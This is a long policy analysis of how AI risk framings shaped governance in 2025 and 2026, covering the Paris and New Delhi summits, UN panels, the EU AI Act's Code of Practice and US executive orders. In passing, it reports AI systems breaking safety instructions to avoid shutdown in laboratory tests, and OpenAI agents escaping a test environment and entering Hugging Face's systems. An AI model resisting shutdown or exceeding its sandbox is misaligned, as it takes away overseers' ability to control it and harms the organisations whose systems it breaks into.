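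Discussion of present harms took place mostly at side events. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy researcher, found that these events engaged seriously with such harms. She singled out a conference by Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems for flaws, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell leads. Russell also fears loss of control, so at least some of the people whom Mitchell accused of drowning out her concerns were helping to organise a discussion of them.

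The summit did produce three things that ethics critics could welcome.

- A new foundation for AI in the public interest, to build open datasets for neglected languages, among other work. Bouverot planned for governments to pay half, with companies and philanthropists paying a quarter each. It resembles the international fund that her commission had proposed.
- An informal coalition on AI's environmental cost, which would agree on common measures and rank products by efficiency. Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's effect on the climate at Hugging Face, where Mitchell also works, hoped it would make companies more open. She pointed out that nobody had all the figures, because developers do not disclose how long they train their models.
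- ROOST, a collection of free online safety tools, which Reich called the summit's bright spot because it combined openness with safety.

All three are voluntary, whereas Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors had asked for rules that bind companies. It is plausible that Nelson influenced the themes of public interest and work, since she sat on the steering committee and both themes match her concerns. But the French commission, whose members included a union representative, had recommended action on both before the committee did its work.

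### From Safety to Security

On 14 February, three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government announced a new agreement with Anthropic at the same time.

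MacCarthy saw this as a victory over the idea that AI could cause extinction, but most of the dangers on the list are ones that people worried about catastrophic risk had described for years. An engineered pandemic would be a catastrophe whether officials call it a safety risk or a security risk. The new name leaves out loss of control, but that alone does not show that the institute's researchers stopped studying it.

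Work on bias was the clearer loser. When Sunak launched the institute in 2023, his government said it would look at everything from bias and misinformation to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. In 2025 the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, MacCarthy wrote that the fate of this work was still unclear and that dropping it would be unfortunate, because some bias has to be fixed in the model itself and not left to the businesses that use it. He is sceptical about extinction risk, and the renaming gave him a shift away from it, but he cared more about the institute continuing to test for discrimination.

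Ministers justified the change on grounds of security and crime and credited no scholar. The British government hoped for good relations with the new administration in Washington, so it also had an obvious reason to stop using a word that Vance had just mocked. The decision matches what innovation-first sceptics wanted, but it is better described as coincidence than influence.

### New Delhi

India, which had co-chaired the Paris meeting, held the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The organisers arranged the programme around "people, planet and progress" and set up seven working groups. One dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the others covered subjects such as skills, inclusion, science and access to computing power. The meeting was mainly about development, and safety was one theme among several, much as it had been in Paris.

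Indian officials did not need Western academics to persuade them of this. Pouget had observed in 2024 that many governments worried most about missing out on AI and would find openness more attractive than a discussion of future risks. India had also tried stricter rules. In March 2024 its government told companies to get permission before releasing certain AI models, but it withdrew the demand soon afterwards when the industry protested.

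## How did present harms and development come to lead UN work on AI?

India's priorities were typical of the United Nations (UN). Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and most are developing countries. Few of these governments oversee a company that could train a frontier model, so a rule about training one would change little in their countries. They worry more about whether their people will be able to use AI and how foreign systems will treat those people.

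The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), made up of 40 experts appointed by the Assembly, collected figures on this gap for its first report. The United States holds 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China holds 15%, and all other countries hold 10%. A UN trade agency counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. A quarter of the world's people are still offline.

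Neglect can also cause direct harm. The panel gives the example of Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Translation software has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis", and has changed "antibiotics" to "insecticides" in a doctor's message about what patients had received intravenously. An ethicist who saw these errors as a present harm and a health minister who saw them as a sign of underdevelopment would both want them fixed.

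Most governments want more AI, whereas Gebru's institute, DAIR, still asks whether to build these systems at all. Better Tigrinya translation would require far more text in the language, and the mass taking of data was one of the harms DAIR complained of in 2023. The UN's agenda therefore combines the critics' concern for rights with a demand for wider use of AI that many critics do not share.

### From UNESCO to the Global Digital Compact

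UN bodies and member states produced five main texts on AI between 2021 and 2024, and catastrophic risk was a minor topic in all of them.

| Text | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, November 2021 | No separate treatment; people should keep the final say over life-and-death decisions | The main subject; opposes social scoring and mass surveillance | Special attention to poorer countries |
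| General Assembly resolution led by the United States, March 2024 | Only general references to accidents and malicious use | States should not use systems that cannot comply with human rights law | The stated purpose |
| General Assembly resolution led by China, July 2024 | Only the general aim of safe and trustworthy AI | Brief | The main subject: skills, infrastructure and access |
| The advisory body's report, September 2024 | Leaves room for a stronger agency if the risks grow | Sorts risks by who is vulnerable | A global fund and a network for building skills |
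| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Accepts that there are new risks to humanity, some still unknown | Human rights and human oversight | Closing digital divides is the first of five objectives; governing AI is the fifth |

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation a year before ChatGPT appeared. The drafters wrote about discrimination, privacy and the environment because ethicists and officials were already discussing those subjects. They could not have been responding to the pause letter or the extinction statement, which came later. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, had no vote on the text because it had left UNESCO in 2018 and did not return until 2023.

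The two General Assembly resolutions came from rival governments seeking support from the same countries. The Biden administration centered its resolution on sustainable development, although the United States had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, less than five months earlier. China followed with a resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. A government that wants almost every state to support its resolution has good reason to write about schools and hospitals, on which states agree, and to leave out human extinction.

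### Who advised the Secretary-General?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023. Officials had first proposed the body in 2020, according to Digital Watch's page on its report *Governing AI for Humanity*, so this plan too was older than the dispute about whether AI could cause extinction.

Two of the 39 members, Alondra Nelson and Abeba Birhane, came from the present-harms side. Birhane is a cognitive scientist who audits the data companies use to train models, and she was later the first author of *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher who had chaired the experts drafting UNESCO's recommendation, was also a member. Another member, Jaan Tallinn, was on the other side. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each had an executive on the body.

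In its final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI sorted risks by who might suffer them. It argued that this would turn officials' attention from abstract dangers to the people exposed and to those who should be held accountable for the harm. Kamala Harris had made a similar point in London when she asked for whom a danger was existential. The body proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a global fund, a framework for sharing data and an AI office in the UN secretariat. It discussed an international AI agency but did not ask states to create one yet.

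The members also polled experts, and printed the answers on risks in one annex and an "opportunity scan" in the next. A later, separate survey, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that many specialists would have ranked the severe dangers higher. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, and put dangerous capabilities, competition between developers and weapons among the most severe. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust judgements of this sort. Critics who focus on present harms could also quote the result, because the 24 kinds extend well beyond loss of control.

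Nelson and Birhane plausibly influenced how the advisory body framed risk, because they were members and the framing matches their work. The influence of the body as a whole is documented, since the scientific panel cites *Governing AI for Humanity* as a source for its view that the UN is the foremost forum on risks of this scale. But the advisory body's 39 members reached their conclusions by majority consensus, and, as with the Senate forums, nobody can say whose argument prevailed. Ruttkamp-Bloem's part in the UNESCO text is easier to establish, because her group prepared the draft that governments then negotiated.

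The UN's decision to put development first can be explained without the present-harms critics. UN members adopted the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015, and the United States and China both wrote their resolutions before the advisory body finished its report. By the standard used for other policies, the agreement between the UN's development agenda and the critics is mostly coincidence, and the interests of member states explain the agenda better.

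### A panel and a yearly dialogue

Leaders agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. Diplomats negotiated the details for months, and the UN General Assembly adopted them on 26 August 2025 in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. Every year the panel must publish a summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond.

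The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and civil society together for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. States set it up to help AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals and close digital divides. They listed seven subjects for it, including gaps in capacity, human rights and open AI models. Concerns about catastrophe would fit under only two of the seven, "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and human oversight.

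Open models are on the list partly because poorer countries need them. The panel explained that a government that downloads a model can keep sensitive data at home, and the developer cannot withdraw access. It weighed these benefits against the danger of misuse. Ng and LeCun also favour open release, but their fear of regulation has little to do with the panel's concern about dependence on foreign suppliers.

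The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* called it a milestone whose success would depend on independence, resources and inclusive participation. Resources are the clearest weakness, because states told the secretariat to support both bodies within its existing budget and invited donors to give more.

More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places (United Nations, 2026). The members chosen came from 37 countries. Several work on subjects close to the present-harms critics' concerns. Sonia Livingstone studies children's lives online, and Vukosi Marivate works on language technology for African languages. But Gebru, Narayanan, Ng, Li and LeCun are not among them. The members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, perhaps the most prominent scientist warning of catastrophe, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino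 journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize and has spent years fighting disinformation.

### What the panel wrote

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its members began the executive summary's account of risks with harms already occurring. They named AI-generated child abuse images, flattering chatbots linked to documented deaths, and criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks. They wrote that many such harms fall mostly on disadvantaged people.

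They also wrote that the gap between what AI can do and what people can do to manage it "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that act towards a goal with little supervision, will obey instructions. In laboratories, some systems had already broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Anne Bouverot, who organised the Paris summit, had said 17 months earlier that there was no evidence of such a risk.

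Development takes up more of the report than loss of control. Three of the eight main findings concern unequal access and what countries need before AI is useful to them, and two concern information and human rights. Only one is mainly about agents, though the members also discuss deception in the finding on measurement. On access, they concluded that buying AI from abroad isn't enough, because a country that relies on foreign models may lose "practical control" over standards and safeguards.

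The panel partly shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how AI spreads. Its members also compared AI to electricity and expect firms to gain little until they reorganise their work. But they opened their report by denying that AI is "simply another emerging technology", pointing out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Economists had drawn the lesson from electricity long before 2025, so the overlap is weak evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor influenced the panel.

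Ressa explained at the launch how 40 people had agreed on the report. In the United Nations' machine-generated transcript, she called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. If so, the passage on loss of control deserves some weight, since the panel included scientists from Russia, China, the United States and eight African countries, which makes the worry harder to dismiss as a Californian preoccupation. However, the panel wrote the report in about a month and a half under Bengio's leadership, and experiments designed to make a model misbehave are poor evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

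The United Nations (2026) press release that day included both framings. Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said AI "will not close divides by itself" and could leave communities dependent on systems that others designed without them in mind.

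An Al Jazeera reporter asked the co-chairs why they had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel and undermine its ability to provide evidence. The members had nevertheless taken a limited step towards a recommendation by calling a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". They thought it could fill a gap left by the AI summits and similar meetings, which they considered partial and ad hoc.

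The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, after contributors sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. The organisers chose four themes: opportunities and implications, bridging AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Severe risks therefore shared one of the four themes with ordinary questions of reliability. The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

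### Red lines and the Security Council

More than 200 public figures, including scientists such as Bengio and Hinton as well as politicians, had already asked for more than dialogue. In September 2025, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, they published a call for "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that every government would forbid. They wanted an international agreement, with means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. Ressa announced the call from the Assembly's podium, five months before her appointment to the panel.

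The signatories gave examples from both camps. They mentioned AI systems that copy themselves without permission and AI control of nuclear weapons, but also mass surveillance and social scoring, both of which UNESCO's members had opposed in 2021. The two sides can support the same ban without agreeing on which dangers matter most. DAIR's founders and Bengio, for example, could both support a prohibition on mass surveillance while disagreeing about much else. Enforcing a ban is harder than agreeing on one. UNESCO's recommendation is not binding, and the signatories were asking governments for much more than that.

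The Security Council, whose 15 members deal with threats to peace, has taken more interest in the severe risks than the Assembly has. It first discussed AI in 2023. On 23 September 2026 it heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing open models. Amodei asked for four things, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026):

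- agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons;
- common standards for testing models;
- stronger systems of evaluation and verification;
- an international mechanism for reporting serious safety incidents.

Altman told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. Bengio, speaking for the panel, called the dangers "real and imminent", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. That was much stronger than the wording the panel had agreed on in July.

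Delangue disagreed with the other two executives about the remedy. OpenAI's agents had broken into his company's systems that summer, and Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council on Risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that Hugging Face had also defended itself with AI. He argued that attacks may increasingly come from closed systems and that defenders need open tools they can afford. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but his point about cost matters for a power grid or hospital in a poor country. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument for spreading AI among defenders.

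The governments disagreed about how to regulate AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to build their own expertise and share good practice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger rules and cross-border cooperation, and the British and French foreign ministers also favoured public regulation. Trump had told the Assembly a day earlier that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.

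In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) responded to that month's warnings as a sceptic. He complained that safety fears had "completely hijacked" public debate, which he thought happened about once a year, and that phrases such as "rogue agency" lead regulators to treat software as if it had a mind. He is right that such language can hide the mistakes of engineers who set up a test badly. But his objection to this language does not apply to Amodei's proposals, since a government can ban AI-designed pathogens or require incident reports without believing that a machine intends anything.

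### Does the development agenda leave severe risks without a forum?

People who fear catastrophe can object that the UN built the panel and the Dialogue for another purpose. The Dialogue lasts two days and spends most of that time on other subjects. The panel may not give advice. Neither may deal with military AI, a restriction that diplomats made explicit during the negotiations. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a draft from June, used the words "non-military domain" in its opening to describe only the Compact, but by August states had applied them to the panel and the Dialogue as well. The two bodies therefore cannot consider whether algorithms interacting with one another could start a war. A European diplomat told Reuters before the Security Council briefing that this was the key question, as The Straits Times reported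 in *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip*.

Defenders of the UN's approach can fairly reply that the panel's report and the Security Council do address severe risks. Frontier developers and a few rich governments also discuss these risks at the summits and in a network of national safety institutes, where most poor countries have no seat. If those countries had nowhere else to raise access and discrimination, they would have little reason to accept rules that others wrote about frontier models.

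Development work can also reduce severe risks. The panel reported that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A criminal could therefore get round a safeguard by switching languages, and better data and local testing would make that harder. The panel also found that poorer countries are more exposed to misuse because they have fewer means to withstand an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor would see this as a case for resilience.

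The objection is still correct that getting a hearing is much less than having a forum that can make decisions. The Security Council could in principle impose obligations, but each of its five permanent members, including the two leading AI powers, has a veto. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* adds that many UN procedures date from the age of the telegram, while AI changes faster than diplomats can reach consensus.

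It is less convincing about the cause. Kratsios and Trump refused global control of AI because they did not want an international body to restrain American companies, and removing skills and languages from the Dialogue's programme would not have changed their minds. The smaller governments that put development first have never blocked a treaty on severe risks, because large governments have never offered them one. The development agenda does take up time, and diplomats who must cover four themes in two days can't negotiate a testing standard.

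States will have a chance to change this arrangement. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must hold talks between governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when states may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

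## Which risks did the European Union put first?

Unlike the UN, the European Union (EU) can make rules that bind companies. Its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers both the discrimination that concerns rights-based critics and the severe dangers that Bengio warns of. The two are in separate parts of the law, and by the summer of 2026 the part on severe dangers was much further along.

### Two parts of one law

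The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The draft borrowed the method of product safety law and sorted AI into four levels of risk. Most of the duties applied to "high-risk" uses, which include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place in education.

Under these rules, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to manage the software's risks, check the data behind it, keep records and make sure a person can oversee it. These duties apply no matter how advanced the software is. This part of the Act fits the present-harms framing and resembles the Biden administration's 2024 memo, but also covers private employers and lenders.

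Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models. Every developer needs a copyright policy. Developers must also document their models, though open-source developers are largely exempt from this. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

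The Act defines systemic risk broadly. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models and able to spread widely and do serious damage, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. An engineered pandemic would qualify, and mass discrimination might. The Act left the choice of which risks developers had to examine to a later document, the Code of Practice.

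### What the 2023 brief changed

The Commission's first draft effectively exempted the developers of general-purpose models, because a model with no particular use could not count as a high-risk use. In April 2023, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues argued in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* that the exemption should be removed. They wrote that some harms come from the model itself, which may produce hate speech or repeat phone numbers and medical documents from its training data. A small firm that adapts the model for screening job applicants cannot see that data, so it cannot fix the problem. They also objected to a proposal that would have let developers escape responsibility by forbidding high-risk uses in their instructions.

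According to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, 57 people and institutions joined the eight lead authors. They wanted rules for the underlying models, which Ng and Li would leave unregulated. Safety advocates also wanted such rules, but mostly because they feared other harms.

The timing makes it hard to credit the brief with the change. The brief noted that national governments had already proposed some duties for the original developers, and that Parliament was reportedly considering them too. Two weeks earlier, *General Purpose AI* (Muller 2023) had described the question as contentious, with proposals ranging from full exclusion to a separate legal status. In June 2023 Parliament voted to make developers of foundation models assess the risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. The brief had asked for something similar, so it plausibly influenced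 Parliament, but ChatGPT had given legislators a strong independent reason to act.

In November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for these models instead of binding rules. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha stood to gain, and France was also pursuing the industrial aims that later shaped the Paris summit. In December the negotiators reached a compromise that gave Parliament binding rules but limited the duty to assess risks to the most capable models.

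The brief therefore won coverage of general-purpose models but lost much of what that coverage was meant to achieve. It had called for a definition wide enough to include face-analysis tools and statistical models that predict health risks from hospital data. A threshold based on computing power selects a few very large models, which are also the ones most likely to interest people worried about catastrophe.

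### Who wrote the Code

European standards bodies were supposed to work out the technical details of the Act, but they needed years. In the meantime, the Act provided a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they are meeting their legal duties, although signing is not conclusive proof.

The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to draft the Code. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) lists them. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. Matthias Samwald led the group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on governance. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was a vice-chair for transparency and copyright. None of the brief's eight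 lead authors was among the 13.

There were nearly 1,000 participants, and each of the first two drafts received hundreds of written responses. But the drafters controlled the text, and their biggest change was to the list of risks.

### How discrimination left the main list

| Version | Where discrimination stood | What it meant for a company |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six systemic risks | Part of the core list |
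| Second draft | One of five "selected" risks, if large-scale and illegal | Treat it as a systemic risk |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Among "other types of risks for potential consideration" | Optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | An example under broader types of risk | Consider it, then decide whether it is systemic |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) favoured risks that develop quickly, are hard to reverse, or allow a small group to do great damage. A biological attack meets all three conditions, while biased hiring usually meets none because it builds up slowly through thousands of separate decisions. The draft also favoured risks that some developers, or other experts, had already shown how to assess. This condition suited leading companies, which were already testing whether their models could help with weapons and cyberattacks. Discrimination stayed on the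 list in that draft, although it fit these criteria less well than the other risks.

The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in March 2025, drew quick protests because it dropped discrimination from the list of risks that companies had to assess. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, blamed a narrow reading of the Act in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). On that reading, a risk counts as systemic only if a model's advanced capabilities cause it, but CDT pointed out that the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained to the Commission that assessing risks to rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code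 of Practice* (2025). On 2 April Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the talks on the code, citing the technology industry's "overwhelming influence".

The legal reading is defensible because small, old models discriminate too, so discrimination is not obviously "specific" to the most advanced ones. But the Act's definition also mentions a model's reach, and a biased model that thousands of businesses build on can do harm on a larger scale than a single firm's software can. The text supports either side, so the drafters had a choice.

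Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the final version, specify four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

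For discrimination, a company has to go through a longer process. It lists possible risks, using examples that include discrimination, privacy and child abuse images, then considers the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. A company could fairly easily argue that bias is not specific to its newest model and end the process there, but it cannot use that argument to avoid testing for loss of control.

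In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) welcomed the final Code for no longer ranking systemic risks, and urged the AI Office to add discrimination to the list in a later revision. Their praise for the change is too generous, because four risks remain compulsory and the rest depend on the company's judgement. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights group WITNESS called the final text more balanced than the drafts but still thought it put private interests ahead of fundamental rights.

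### Companies or safety researchers?

Companies had a motive to shorten the list of risks. Torchio and Goodger write that industry, particularly foreign companies, strongly opposed strict measures on risk and repeatedly threatened not to sign the Code. They also cite Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, as reporting that industry had privileged access to the Commission. The drafters also held workshops for developers. Among the largest companies, only Meta refused to sign the final Code.

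But lobbying explains why discrimination was dropped better than it explains why other risks stayed. Many firms would also have been glad to drop the duty to assess loss of control. Hugging Face had objected to the selected risks since the first draft. It wanted companies to focus on "risks that present more immediate concerns" rather than on predictions about technology years away, according to Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*.

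Bengio's role better explains why loss of control stayed on the list of risks. He signed the chapter as one of its chairs, so his influence on the Code as a whole is documented. His influence on discrimination's removal from the list is only plausible, because Samwald's group handled risk assessment and nobody has publicly credited Bengio with the change.

The normal-technology view had little visible effect on the Code, since signatories accept the precautionary principle, which supports action before scientists can fully assess a risk. The Paris summit also did little to constrain the EU. Five months after Bouverot kept loss of control off the summit's agenda, the Code's drafters made it one of four risks that companies must examine.

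### The 2026 postponement

The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, as part of a wider plan to simplify digital rules. The amending law, usually called the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules on hiring and credit were due to apply.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
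| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A company that releases a frontier model in the EU today can face an investigation over loss of control, while an employer whose software unfairly rejects job applicants has 16 more months before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. Older laws against discrimination still cover the employer, but they don't require anyone to test the software before it is used.

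The technical standards provide an innocent explanation. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies writing them, expected to take up to three years. Without the standards, companies would have had little guidance on how to prove that they met the high-risk duties, whereas developers of general-purpose models already had the Code. The press reported in May 2025 that the Commission might pause the Act, but Torchio and Goodger add that officials had considered a pause only in case the standards ran into trouble.

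The amendment also suggests that legislators were not singling out discrimination rules for delay. They delayed the rules for medical devices and machinery as well. Their last major dispute, in April 2026, was about the list of products covered by safety law, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They set fixed dates, so the high-risk duties are due to start even if the standards are not ready.

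Some changes even help people worried about present harms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. A company can hardly check whether its software treats ethnic groups differently if it is not allowed to know who belongs to which group. From 2 December 2026, the amended Act also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

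The amendment also had the stated aim of reducing the burden on companies, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes, so missing standards do not fully explain the delay. Legislators also chose to give general-purpose models a stopgap, but not high-risk uses, when they wrote the Act, because ChatGPT had made powerful models the urgent subject. The delay is therefore better evidence of slow standards and pressure to simplify than of defeat for the critics focused on present harms, though it sets back their priorities most. Those critics might worry because Colorado's legislators replaced a similar law before it applied.

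The earlier date does not guarantee strict enforcement either. The AI Office promised a year of leniency to companies that signed the Code. In April 2025 it had only about 140 employees, including lawyers and administrative staff, according to Eunews. Torchio and Goodger wanted it to hire more technical experts. They expect a review of the Code by 2027, which would give critics a chance to put discrimination back on the main list before the postponed rules on hiring and credit take effect.

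## Did the AI incidents of 2026 weaken the sceptics' hold on US policy?

European drafters put loss of control on their main list of AI risks in 2025. Officials in Washington were removing rules that year, and most paid loss of control little attention until a series of incidents in 2026. Innovation-first sceptics lost a good deal of support in Congress because of the incidents. The White House responded with voluntary measures, while Trump kept ridiculing the fear of an AI takeover.

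### What happened

The first alarm came in the spring, from a model's abilities rather than an accident. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because it was so good at finding software flaws. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Anthropic shared the model with the government and a few technology companies and financial institutions. The White House then stopped Anthropic from giving it to more companies. The administration was therefore already deciding who could use one company's product, even though it opposed licences.

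In the summer of 2026, AI agents entered the systems of real organisations during tests. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, connected to the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Hundreds of agents had worked together. Anthropic reported a similar incident.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Four days after Coxon left, Dario Amodei urged companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours.

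Narayanan and Kapoor had told governments not to act on probabilities like Hubinger's figure. The incidents did not make that figure more exact, but they gave legislators actual events to discuss.

### The order Trump nearly did not sign

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that officials drafted an executive order because of Mythos and similar models. The draft invited companies to submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony when executives were already on their way. He told reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

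Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. An unnamed source told Axios the executive order was "just something doomers wanted". Semafor reported that the callers had allies at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office. Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but still attended briefings on the order, where he reportedly said he would not oppose it. He later told Trump that voluntary tests could work like a licence and a future administration could easily make them compulsory.

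Sacks took a harder line than the best-known academic doubters. That same month, Narayanan and Kapoor had ranked a rumoured order on voluntary testing near the bottom of their scale of extraordinary measures. The dispute also complicates the argument about regulatory capture. Meta and Musk's xAI are leading developers too, and their lobbying against the plan is odd if the tests would have protected them from competition.

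Trump's supporters were divided. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested a system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses to approve medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, answered publicly that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before their release. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing. The Institute campaigns for such rules, but in later polls by others, most voters also wanted more regulation.

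Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a three-stage process.

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
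3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that people who defend important systems can use the model early.

Trump ruled out using this process to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". He cited no outside expert. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes from the May draft, a shorter access period and the addition of the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted. Some in the industry had wanted only 14 days. The calls to Trump delayed the order by twelve days but did not stop it, and they probably helped to shorten the access period.

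The tests cover only hacking, so a model would not qualify for being able to help someone make a biological weapon or for escaping its developer's control. Much of the order concerns defence. Agencies were to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, and to set up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws. These measures resemble the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended in an essay in May. But the essay mentioned the rumoured order, so officials had started work on it before the essay appeared, and the match is better described as coincidence. The order provided no new money. The budget office only had to check whether existing grant programmes had funds to spare for AI tools that detect flaws.

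### A review that nobody can read

The administration finished the details of the review by the beginning of August but has kept them secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that outsiders did not know what standards the companies had to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company took part. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

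According to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relied on reporting by Axios, developers keep the models in secure environments during the review, and their own staff have limited use of them for 30 days. Open-weight models are exempt. The exemption suits LeCun and Ng, although nobody has connected it to either of them.

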